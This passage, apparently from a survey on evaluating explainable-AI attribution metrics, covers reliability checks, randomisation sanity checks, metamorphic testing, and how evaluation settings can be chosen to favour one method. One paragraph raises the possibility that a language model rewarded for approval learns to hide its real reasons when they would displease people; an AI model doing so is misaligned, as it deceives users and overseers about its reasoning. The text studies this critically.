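When no correct explanation is known, evaluators cannot check whether a metric measures what it should (its validity). They can still check whether it gives similar results under similar conditions (its reliability) by comparing its scores with one another. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence tests, because nobody can check a test score against a person's true intelligence.

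### Checks borrowed from psychology

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues applied psychologists' reliability statistics to metrics for image explanations. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ran four explainers on 10,000 test images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network. Two of their metrics were removal tests, one replacing the most important pixels first and the other replacing the least important first.

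They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the explainers, and measured how far the examiners agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often call anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently. An explainer that ranks best on average may therefore do badly on a particular image.

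Agreement can be low even when the metric is sound, because SHAP might really be more faithful on a picture of a frog and plain gradients on a picture of a truck. Two other results are stronger evidence of a flaw in the metric. When the test replaced the least important pixels first, using the average colour, the edge detector scored among the best methods. It gives low importance to flat areas of colour, and painting over those removes little information. For SHAP, the output drops in the two removal tests had a correlation of 0.77 across images, although a good explanation should make one drop large and the other small. Presumably the network loses confidence quickly on some images whichever pixels are replaced.

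Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and say their figures may not hold for others. They recommend that evaluators repeat the checks on their own model and data, an approach that *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted.

### MetaQuantus

MetaQuantus, the software that accompanies *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tests a metric by comparing its scores for the same images before and after a disturbance. Comparing scores for different images would mix the metric's noise with real differences between explanations. A disturbance is minor if the model still predicts the same class, and disruptive if the prediction changes. A good metric's scores should stay nearly the same after a minor disturbance and change after a disruptive one.

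Hedström and colleagues disturb either the input or the model. For a minor disturbance, they might add noise between −0.001 and 0.001 to every pixel, or multiply every weight by a random number that averages 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.001. For a disruptive one, the pixel noise runs from 0 to 1, or the standard deviation is 2. They then average four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

overall score = ¼ × [p₁ + (1 − p₂) + R + W]

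- p₁ is the average p-value from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks for a systematic shift between the scores before and after a minor disturbance. A high value means no detectable shift.
- p₂ is the same quantity for a disruptive disturbance, where a shift is desirable.
- R is the share of explainers' ranks that stay the same after a minor disturbance.
- W is the share of scores that get worse after a disruptive one.

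If a metric's scores rise and fall at random, with no overall shift, the p-value p₁ will average about 0.5 whether the changes are small or large, so R is the better guide to whether a minor disturbance matters.

To check the software, Hedström and colleagues tested it on two fake metrics that ignored the model and the explanation. One always returned the same scores, so it was perfectly stable but never reacted to any change. Its four numbers averaged 0.5. The other returned unrelated random scores, and its four numbers averaged about 0.31. A real metric should therefore score well above 0.5.

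The main experiment tested ten metrics on four image datasets. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet photographs, with a standard network and three explainers. R and W are averages over disturbances of the input and of the model.

| Metric | Family | R (ranks unchanged) | W (scores worse) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping, a deletion test | Faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
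| Randomisation check | Randomisation | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | Complexity | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing Game | Localisation | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Fake metric with constant scores | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the pixels' total importance with the resulting change in the model's output. Its overall score is slightly below that of the constant fake, but the gap is well within the margin of error. Its R is 0.34, which is what chance would give with three explainers. Some of this instability arises because the metric draws both the pixels and their replacement colours at random, so averaging over more draws should help. Pixel-Flipping did much better here, but on handwritten digits, with six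 explainers, its R fell to 0.30, compared with 0.17 by chance.

The Pointing Game has the opposite problem. It checks whether the pixel that the explanation ranks as most important lies inside a box around the object. If the box fills much of the picture, even a ruined explanation will often pass. On average across the four datasets, the robustness and randomisation families scored highest and the complexity family scored lowest.

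Hedström and colleagues also used the overall score to compare 12 combinations of settings for Faithfulness Correlation, including three kinds of replacement value. Replacing 102 pixels at a time with the average colour scored highest, but all 12 combinations scored much the same. The choice of replacement value can change which explainer does best on a removal test, so several settings can look about equally reliable while favouring different explainers, and MetaQuantus cannot show which of those settings is right.

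### The randomisation check

One of the best-known metrics in the table has been disputed. It comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanation after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so they expected its explanations to change. They measured the change with rank correlations and image-similarity scores.

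Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the check. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop barely changed even when the weights in every layer were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explainers that fail the check are unfit for tasks such as debugging a model. Critics then showed that some of the failures came from choices in the test's design.

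**Normalisation.** *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, also found that Integrated Gradients explanations of handwritten digits hardly changed when the network's parameters were randomised. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced this result to how the group had prepared the numbers. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black. When Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, it gives every black pixel an importance of zero, whatever the network, so the explanations before and after randomisation shared hundreds of zeros. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half their places.

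The group had also dropped the signs, which makes (3, −2) and (−3, 2) identical. The correlation fell to 0 as the scrambling went on when the signs were kept, but settled near 0.4 when they were dropped and the black pixels were left out. Two random explanations would get about the same 0.4 if both were multiplied by the same image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations with and without signs, and they differ in the same way.

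When a picture contains only a digit, a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to the digit, so correct explanations of the two would look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks that avoid this problem. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test, as did plain gradients. Most of the evidence is example heatmaps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop never depends on the model.

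Scrambling a network's weights from the output down leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers filter out the grass in a photograph, the grass still can't affect the scrambled network's output, and a faithful explanation should still give it no importance. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also proves that strong signals from the early layers tend to stay influential. Suppose two neurons feed into a unit through random weights, and one is five times as active as the other. By the paper's formula, when the stronger neuron raises the unit's value, the weaker one raises it more only about 6% of the time.

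In some networks, skip connections also carry signals around the scrambled layer. Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network and found that its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong. Scrambling from the input upwards avoids part of this problem, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the check in both directions.

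The critics were partly defending their own work. Sundararajan and Taly had helped invent Integrated Gradients, and Binder and several co-authors had invented layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and also did badly on the check. Their objections still hold, because they concern calculations that anyone can repeat. The objections show that failing this check is weaker evidence against Guided Backprop than it first seemed, but they don't show that Guided Backprop is faithful.

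Researchers still use the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. Sarpong and Commey call passing it necessary but not sufficient, and repeat the verdict on Guided Backprop. However, passing is necessary only if the scrambled model relies on different features from the original.

### Reliable metrics that measure the wrong property

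Binder and colleagues found a more basic fault when they used the check to rank explainers. It rewards low similarity between the explanations before and after scrambling, and they measured similarity with SSIM, a score that compares two pictures patch by patch. One factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of independent noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes this factor very small. An explainer that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps to explain why they did so well.

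Binder and colleagues got a very different ranking from a removal test. When they replaced the most important regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Removal tests have their own biases, so this doesn't settle which explainers are better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation check only as a yes-or-no test of whether an explanation responds to the scrambling at all.

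MetaQuantus gave this same check an overall score of 0.70, level with the best metric on ImageNet. It used rank correlation instead of SSIM, but independent noise also brings rank correlation close to zero. The score means that the check is fairly stable under minor disturbances and reacts to disruptive ones. But the check measures how much explanations change, and noise changes the most, so anyone who used it to choose the most faithful explainer could end up choosing one that outputs random numbers.

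Hedström and colleagues have since revised the check. Their version, Efficient MPRT, scrambles the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies it to remote sensing images, gives the formula as

score = (complexity after scrambling − complexity before) / complexity before

If the entropy of an explanation rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. Noise is about equally complex before and after scrambling, so it scores near 0 and no longer ranks first. But if scrambling moved all the importance from one pixel to another, the score would also be 0, although the explanation had changed completely.

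Robustness metrics did well on MetaQuantus too, but they can also measure the wrong thing, because a network's outputs for two nearly identical images may differ greatly. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the network misclassified about half of the copies of an image after the researchers added noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. If the explanation changes along with the prediction, the explainer may be right, in which case the low robustness score reflects a weakness of the network. Kiourti and colleagues propose comparing explanations only between images to which the network gives nearly the same score for the same class.

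The opposite mistake is to credit a network with stability that depends on the explainer. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared heatmaps for 2,430 chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning and measured how much they overlapped. The network InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with an explainer called LayerCAM (an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70), but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69). A hospital that compared the networks with only one of these explainers would have missed the reversal.

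### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers also have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. One solution is metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold between several outputs. For example, if every street is two-way, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the shortest route from B to A, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct length. MetaQuantus tests whether metrics satisfy relations of this kind.

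In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) apply the idea to explanations of models that perform about equally well. They trained 85 models on a table of Californian house prices and 85 on a table of wine quality. For each table, they kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test cases and counted how often SHAP and LIME violated five relations.

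| Relation that should hold | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
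| Shifting a feature of almost no importance changes neither the prediction nor the explanation much | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in the same ratio as their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were far better than random ones at ranking features by their effect. The sizes of the attributions were a much poorer guide, as the last row shows. The third relation did worst on houses. It requires two things to be true at once, so if each were a coin toss, the violation rate would be 75%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that when explanations of similar models differ, the difference often comes from the explainer rather than the models. That conclusion rests on few cases, because two models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons with SHAP and at most 3% with LIME. The top features may have matched so often with LIME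 because the same feature really dominates in every model, or because LIME smooths out real differences between them.

A violation doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier model f = 3x₁ + x₂, but now with both features averaging zero, the exact Shapley values at the point (0.1, 2) are 0.3 and 2, so x₂ ranks first. Yet raising x₁ by 1 adds 3 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 adds only 1. SHAP would therefore violate the first relation even if calculated correctly, because Shapley values are not slopes. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, which may be part of the reason it had fewer violations in most rows.

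## Choosing settings so that a favoured method wins, and safeguards

Reliability tests such as MetaQuantus cannot show which settings are right, so evaluators usually copy the settings of an earlier paper. Earlier papers differ, so evaluators have several respectable settings to choose from. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) asked how far someone could steer a comparison just by choosing among such settings.

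They used a deletion test, in which a smaller area under the curve is better, and varied three settings:

- the number of pixels removed at each step, which was 14, 28 or 56 for small images and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet photographs
- the replacement value, which was Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blurred copy of the image
- whether to normalise the attributions first

These make 18 combinations, but probably only nine differ in substance. Normalising usually shifts and stretches all the attributions together, which leaves the order of the pixels unchanged, and a deletion area depends only on that order.

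Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let F be the metric, e an explanation, a the settings, and A the list of settings that other researchers would accept. To flatter one explainer, the manipulator looks for the a in A that gives the best F(e, a). To flatter it in a comparison, the manipulator looks for the a in A that maximises

F(e_m, a) − Σ F(e_m′, a)

where e_m comes from the favoured explainer and the sum covers its rivals. (For a deletion area the signs flip, since lower is better.) With only 18 combinations, a program can try them all.

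### What the search achieved

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing the replacement value alone changed which method won. Plain gradients, which the paper calls Saliency, won with uniform noise, and LRP won with blurring.

| Replacement value | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 25.19 | **20.23** | 23.94 |
| Blurring | **19.31** | 22.96 | 24.87 |

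Both replacement values are common in published work, so a reader who saw either row alone would have no reason to object.

The next table shows the comparisons for two other datasets, PneumoniaMNIST (small chest X-rays) and ImageNet (photographs). The usual settings are uniform noise, no normalisation, and steps of 28 pixels for PneumoniaMNIST or 224 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
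|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | Nobody (usual settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Plain gradients | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |
| ImageNet | Nobody (usual settings) | 129.61 | **124.93** | 128.72 |
| ImageNet | LRP | 128.02 | **123.93** | 131.97 |
| ImageNet | Plain gradients | 167.14 | **147.56** | 167.74 |
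| ImageNet | KernelSHAP | 74.93 | **74.21** | 74.66 |

On the X-rays, changing the settings could make any of the three explainers win. The clearest effect was LRP's fall from first to a distant last. Plain gradients and KernelSHAP each beat the other under some settings, but only by about 2% on 500 images, with no reported margin of error, so their order could be noise.

Choosing settings did not always change the winner. On ImageNet, plain gradients won under every setting in the table, and the settings most favourable to KernelSHAP only narrowed the gap from 2.9% to 0.6%. Plain gradients also won all the published comparisons on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The search produced three different winners on only one of the four datasets.

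### Gains that come from a change of scale

Wickstrøm and colleagues also report large gains for individual explainers. On MNIST, the best settings for LRP lowered its score from 25.20 to 7.86 (lower is better). Across all datasets and explainers, scores fell by 66% to 82%.

Much of this is a change of scale, because the areas do not seem to be adjusted for the number of steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time gives a curve with 28 points and 27 gaps, while removing 56 at a time gives 14 points and 13 gaps. If each gap counts as one unit wide, the larger steps shrink the area to 13/27, or 48%, even if the model's output falls in the same way. When the search favoured KernelSHAP on MNIST, all three explainers' scores fell to 48% of their usual values. Removing 14 pixels at a time should multiply the area by 55/27, or 2.04, and in the PneumoniaMNIST row that favours LRP,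 all three scores are 2.04 to 2.05 times their usual values.

Larger steps alone would therefore lower LRP's MNIST score from 25.20 to about 12.1. The best settings probably used those steps, and if so, about three quarters of the gain came from the scale. Dividing each area by the number of gaps would remove that part of the gain.

The scale also exaggerates how much the search widens a method's lead. LRP's lead over KernelSHAP on the X-rays appears to grow from 0.75 to 1.77, but the ratio between their scores hardly changes. The scale does not cause the reversals in ranking, because every explainer in a comparison takes the same number of steps.

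### Deliberate manipulation and innocent selection

A company that runs such a search and publishes only the winning row is cheating, but a careful researcher can end up with the same row. For example, a new explainer might do badly with uniform noise. The researcher reasonably suspects that noise makes the digits look unnatural, switches to blurring, sees a better result and stops there. If the first result had been good, the researcher might never have questioned the noise.

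Trying only a few settings can make a favoured explainer win by chance. If three explainers were equally good and each setting ranked them at random, a researcher who tried three settings would have a 70% chance of seeing the favoured explainer win at least once (1 − (2/3)³). With nine settings, the chance would be 97%. Real settings are related to one another, so the true chances are lower, but readers can't tell from the published score how many settings the researcher tried. A safeguard therefore has to work without anyone knowing the researcher's motives.

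Seth and Sankarapu list two further kinds of manipulation that do not involve changing the settings. One is to use adversarial inputs, which make explanations look robust when they would fail in practice. The other is to optimise explanations for the metric, which researchers now do openly.

### Training an explainer on the metric that judges it

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, train a neural network to produce explanations, and ten faithfulness metrics help to decide what it learns:

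1. They run up to 14 existing explainers on each input and discard near-duplicates.
2. They score the remaining explanations on all ten metrics and drop any that falls below a threshold on even one.
3. They train the network to imitate the explanations that survive.
4. They gradually shift the training towards a second goal, a high correlation between the total importance of removed features and the change in the model's output.
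5. They rank the finished explainer against the existing ones on the same ten metrics, using inputs kept out of the training.

DeepFaith had the best average rank, or tied for it, on all 12 tasks. Testing on new inputs guards against memorised explanations but not against bias in the ten metrics, because the same metrics were used to choose the training examples and evaluate the result. As with DiffIG, the explainer rewarded for its insertion and deletion scores, DeepFaith's ranking mainly shows that its training worked.

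*Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, the later conference version (2026), says in its abstract that the group's explainer outperforms all earlier methods on all the faithfulness metrics. The average ranks do not support this claim, because they run from 1.8 to 4.4 and an explainer that came first on every metric would have an average of 1.

Weak settings for rival methods can also make a favoured explainer win, even if nobody changes the metric. In this comparison, LIME and KernelSHAP got only ten samples per explanation. A linear fit to ten results cannot determine the separate effects of more than about a dozen image patches, so their explanations of images with many patches were rough estimates. KernelSHAP still had the second-best average rank on one of the six image tasks, but either method might have ranked higher with more samples.

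Guo and colleagues defend their approach with a proof that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics at once, and they present that explanation as a substitute for the missing ground truth. The proof assumes that a single explanation gives the highest possible correlation for every choice of removed groups. Even the bank's rule, which approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job and a deposit, has no such explanation. For an approved applicant, removing the job, the deposit or both lowers the output by 1. If an evaluator compares removing nothing, the job, and both, an explanation that gives the deposit zero will get the highest correlation. If the evaluator compares removing nothing, the deposit, and both, the highest correlation will go to an explanation that gives the job zero. No useful explanation can give both features zero, so the theorem does not supply a correct answer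 even for this two-feature model.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to rank features, directly using the area under the insertion curve as the training objective. Training keeps a random number of the top-ranked features, replaces the rest, and rewards rankings that keep the explained model's output close to the original. As the title indicates, the method is for people who already accept this definition of faithfulness.

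Møller and colleagues score insertion with blurring and deletion with zeros. As they define the two curves, insertion and deletion would be mirror images if they shared a replacement value, so the second score is an extra check only because the replacement differs. They also report good results on tests not used in training, including a stability test and the randomisation check. These results are better evidence than another win on the training metric, but an explainer can pass both tests without being faithful. Removal tests with other replacement values, or tests on networks with weights set by hand, would be more informative.

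Training on a weak metric could do more harm in language models that explain their own answers. One such metric adds words to a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them. According to *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), a model rewarded for doing well on this metric could learn to repeat the whole input, which would include every word that mattered without showing the reader which ones they were. The paper also raises the worse possibility that a model rewarded for people's approval as well might learn to explain itself faithfully except where its real reasons would displease them.

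### Averaging ranks over all accepted settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a safeguard called Mean Resilience Rank. The evaluator ranks the explainers under every accepted setting, starting from 0, then divides each rank by the number of explainers and averages the results for each explainer. With three explainers, first place counts as 0, second as 0.33 and third as 0.67, so a lower average is better.

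| Dataset | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | **0.22** | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 | 0.44 | **0.22** |
| PneumoniaMNIST | **0.21** | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet | **0.26** | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| All four | **0.29** | 0.41 | 0.31 |

These averages are hard to reconcile with the scores in the same paper. Plain gradients won every published comparison on FashionMNIST and ImageNet, yet they have the worst average rank on both. They may have done badly under settings the paper doesn't show, but a search for settings that favour a rival should have found some of those. LRP's rank on FashionMNIST has a standard deviation of zero, which would mean it came second under every setting, but it came last under the usual settings. The table therefore illustrates the procedure but is poor evidence that LRP is the best of the three.

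The procedure stops an evaluator from reporting only the most flattering setting on an agreed list. It also removes the problem of scale, since ranks don't depend on the number of steps. But it takes more computing time. One MNIST image needs 28 runs of the model per explainer under the usual settings and 588 under all 18, or 21 times as many. Skipping the redundant normalisation would halve the 588. Wickstrøm and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs because larger images take much more computing time.

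The list of accepted settings can still be manipulated. With the MNIST scores from the beginning of this discussion, for example, other blurring strengths might rank the explainers in the same order as the first one did.

| Accepted settings | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise and one strength of blurring | 0.33 | **0.17** | 0.50 |
| Uniform noise and three strengths of blurring | **0.17** | 0.25 | 0.58 |

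Someone who favours LRP could make it win by adding two more strengths of blurring, and could describe this as being thorough. The choice of rival methods also affects the result. If KernelSHAP were left out of the first row, LRP and plain gradients would tie, even though their own scores would not change.

Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that drawing up the list takes expertise and that a bad list could make manipulation easier. Some exclusions are easy to justify. For example, replacing pixels with black makes little sense for digits on a black background, because it may not change the picture. It is harder to decide whether three strengths of blurring count as one setting or three. Giving each type of replacement equal weight would prevent the padding in this example, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a type.

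Averaging also doesn't remove the advantage of an explainer trained on deletion scores, which could do well under every setting on the list. An average over all datasets can hide an explainer's failure on one of them, so Wickstrøm and colleagues advise publishing the ranks for each dataset as well.

### The Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova designed a card to improve reporting. In its "gaming risk" field, whoever introduces a metric has to describe how an explainer could score well without improving on the quality the metric is supposed to measure. Other fields cover known failures and which quality should take priority if the metric conflicts with another.

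Their worked example is a card for the deletion test. Its entry on gaming risk describes an explainer that picks pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the model loses confidence for the wrong reason. The risk is real, but the card lists it as a way to get a high deletion area, when a loss of confidence makes the area smaller and smaller is better. The entry on correlated features has the same reversal. A reader who followed the card literally would rank explainers in reverse order, so reviewers would need to check a card's contents as well as whether a paper has one.

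A completed card can warn readers about an explainer trained on the metric, if the card's author thought of that risk and was willing to publicise it. The card does much less to prevent researchers from choosing settings that favour one method. The worked card notes that the deletion test is highly sensitive to the replacement value, but the template has no field for the settings used in a particular comparison. The card also accompanies the study that introduces a metric, while the MNIST reversal could happen in any later study that uses the metric. Researchers in a later study could publish either row of scores without having to fill in a card.

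### A checklist for reporting attributions

Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, including those that introduce no metric. Several items concern the explainer's settings, such as its reference values, how it treats absent features, and how many samples it takes. Reporting the number of samples would show readers that LIME had only ten.

The checklist is weaker on metric settings. It calls for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Researchers can choose the faithfulness measure from a list that includes infidelity, remove-and-retrain, and the area under an insertion or deletion curve, so they can try them all and report only the best result. The checklist has no explicit item for the replacement value the metric used.

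Of the two worked examples, the one for a credit model reports an infidelity of 0.012 and the amount of noise used, so another researcher could repeat the test. The one for Integrated Gradients on photographs reports an insertion area of 0.74 but not the replacement value. It does state that Integrated Gradients started from a blurred image. If the insertion test did too, the shared starting point could have raised the score.

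Saifullah and colleagues showed that full disclosure is practical by publishing the settings of every metric in DocXEval, including the number of altered inputs per explanation. Anyone who doubts their ranking can rerun it with other values. Readers still can't see which settings a team tried and abandoned before publication. To rule out this hidden selection, researchers would have to publish their list of accepted settings before computing any scores, and then report the result for every setting on it. None of the three proposals requires this.

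## Choosing the test by the use of the explanation

Publishing a list of accepted settings in advance helps only if the choice of settings can be justified. Several groups of researchers try to justify it by what the explanation will be used for. A developer looking for a bug, an auditor checking for discrimination and a rejected loan applicant want different things from an explanation, so the same test may not suit all three.

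### Which qualities people want for which use

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people how much 12 qualities of an explanation would matter for different uses. Thirty-five experts, mostly researchers, each considered one of five applications: investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. They rated every quality from 1 to 5 for up to six uses, which included improving the model, auditing it and making a decision with its help. Thirty-two crowd workers who owned financial assets did the same for the investment application, after some training on what the qualities meant. They did not rate the qualities for model improvement, since few of them had ever built a model.

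The table shows some of the average ratings for both groups together.

| Quality | Judging what the AI can do | Making a decision | Learning about the subject | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Stability across similar cases | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 4.28 |

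Participants rated faithfulness highest overall, and its lead was largest for auditing. Of the four qualities in the table, completeness had the ratings that varied most with the use, differing by almost a full point between making a decision and auditing. Whatever the use, participants also gave high ratings to two qualities that existing metrics hardly cover, which are whether an explanation conveys how certain the model is and whether it makes its own limitations clear. Liao and colleagues point out that forward simulation doesn't measure whether an explanation conveys certainty. A doctor who takes advice from an AI needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from predicting its output. They suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

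Experts and lay people mostly agreed, except about tailoring explanations to the user. For the task of adjusting how a system uses the user's data, lay participants rated tailoring at 4.09 and experts rated it at 2.94, so a metric designed only by experts could easily leave tailoring out.

The survey recorded participants' opinions but did not have them use explanations for any task. The statistical evidence that experts' priorities depend on how an explanation will be used is also hard to assess. The paper reports a p-value of 0.038, but the F statistic printed beside it would give a far smaller one, so one of the two must be a misprint.

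Liao and colleagues suggest turning the ratings into weights, so that a researcher could add up an explainer's scores separately for each use. But in a weighted sum, strengths can make up for even a serious weakness. If an auditor used the combined ratings directly as weights, an explanation with no faithfulness and full marks on the other 11 qualities would get 89% of the maximum. An auditor would do better to require a minimum level of faithfulness before weighing the other qualities.

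### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt want to test the explainer with computed tests and its presentation with user studies. They compare this to software testing, where programmers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole application, and finally whether it meets the users' needs. For example, an evaluator could separately test three components of LIME: how it divides the input into features, how it samples altered copies of the input, and how it fits the linear model.

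Testing each part of an explanation method separately could locate faults that don't show up in a single overall score. On computer-drawn pictures of birds, LIME found the bird but not the parts that mattered, because its image segments separated the bird from the background but not the bird's parts from each other. Someone checking the segments alone would have seen this before running LIME on the network.

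In this scheme, the use of the explanation matters most at the later stages. Sokol and Vogt give the example of an underground map that leaves out distances and directions. It is accurate enough for a passenger changing trains but would mislead someone walking between two stations. They argue that results from user studies often do not apply in other settings, so researchers should save these expensive studies for well-defined uses.

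Sokol and Vogt also say that a new method for producing counterfactual explanations would need only computed tests, because earlier studies have thoroughly tested that type of explanation with people. This is hard to reconcile with their point about settings, since people may understand a counterfactual about a loan and still misread one about a tumour. They acknowledge that they offer a way of reasoning about evaluation, not a fixed procedure. An evaluator who follows them still has to decide which computed test measures correctness.

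### What a faithfulness test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues argue that this decision is unavoidable, because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy and accuracy requires a definite claim. A list of attributions is not a definite claim, since it can be read in several ways and may be accurate on one reading but not on another. For example, if an explainer gives a borrower's debts an attribution of 3, this could mean that the risk score would fall by 3 without the debts, that it rises by 3 for every extra unit of debt, or just that debt matters more than a feature with an attribution of 2.

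To turn faithfulness into a test, an evaluator has to make three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one score

To compute infidelity, the metric that treats attributions as slopes, evaluators subtract random amounts from copies of the original input and compare the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change. The score is the average squared difference between the two, so a lower score is better.

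Changing any one of the three choices gives a different metric. For example, suppose an explanation of the earlier model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 5) gives attributions of (3, 5). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5. For these same altered inputs, reading the attributions as slopes gives predicted falls of 3 × 1 = 3 and 5 × 5 = 25, while reading them as amounts contributed gives 3 and 5, which match the actual falls.

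How a test combines results can matter just as much. Suppose one explanation has squared errors of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four comparisons, and another has 0, 0, 0 and 3. The second has the lower average, 0.75 against 1, but the first has the smaller maximum error, 1 against 3. An auditor who worries about a single serious mistake could reasonably prefer the first.

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight existing metrics in this way. Four of them show how the choices vary.

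| Metric | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger total importance goes with a larger fall in output | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The chosen words deleted | The output falls | One result |
| Sufficiency | Everything but the chosen words deleted | The output stays high | One result |
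| PGU | Noise added to the least important features | The output hardly changes | Average |

If they are right, much of the disagreement between metrics comes from measuring different things rather than from measurement error. Averaging may reduce measurement error, but an average of comprehensiveness and sufficiency measures neither property. Klein and colleagues advise ranking explainers on many metrics and averaging the ranks, which is a problem at least when only one of those properties matters to the user.

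Shanklin and colleagues argue convincingly about what counts as success, but less convincingly about replacement values. They leave open whether the replacement value is part of an explanation's meaning or a detail of how to measure it. This affects how to read the MNIST comparison in which plain gradients scored best with uniform noise and LRP scored best with blurring. Both rankings could be correct if the replacement value is part of the meaning, but at least one is wrong if it is a measurement detail.

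### A refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to a case in which the law demands an explanation. When an American lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a way to choose these reasons when the decision comes from a machine learning model, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. Their procedure has four steps:

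1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
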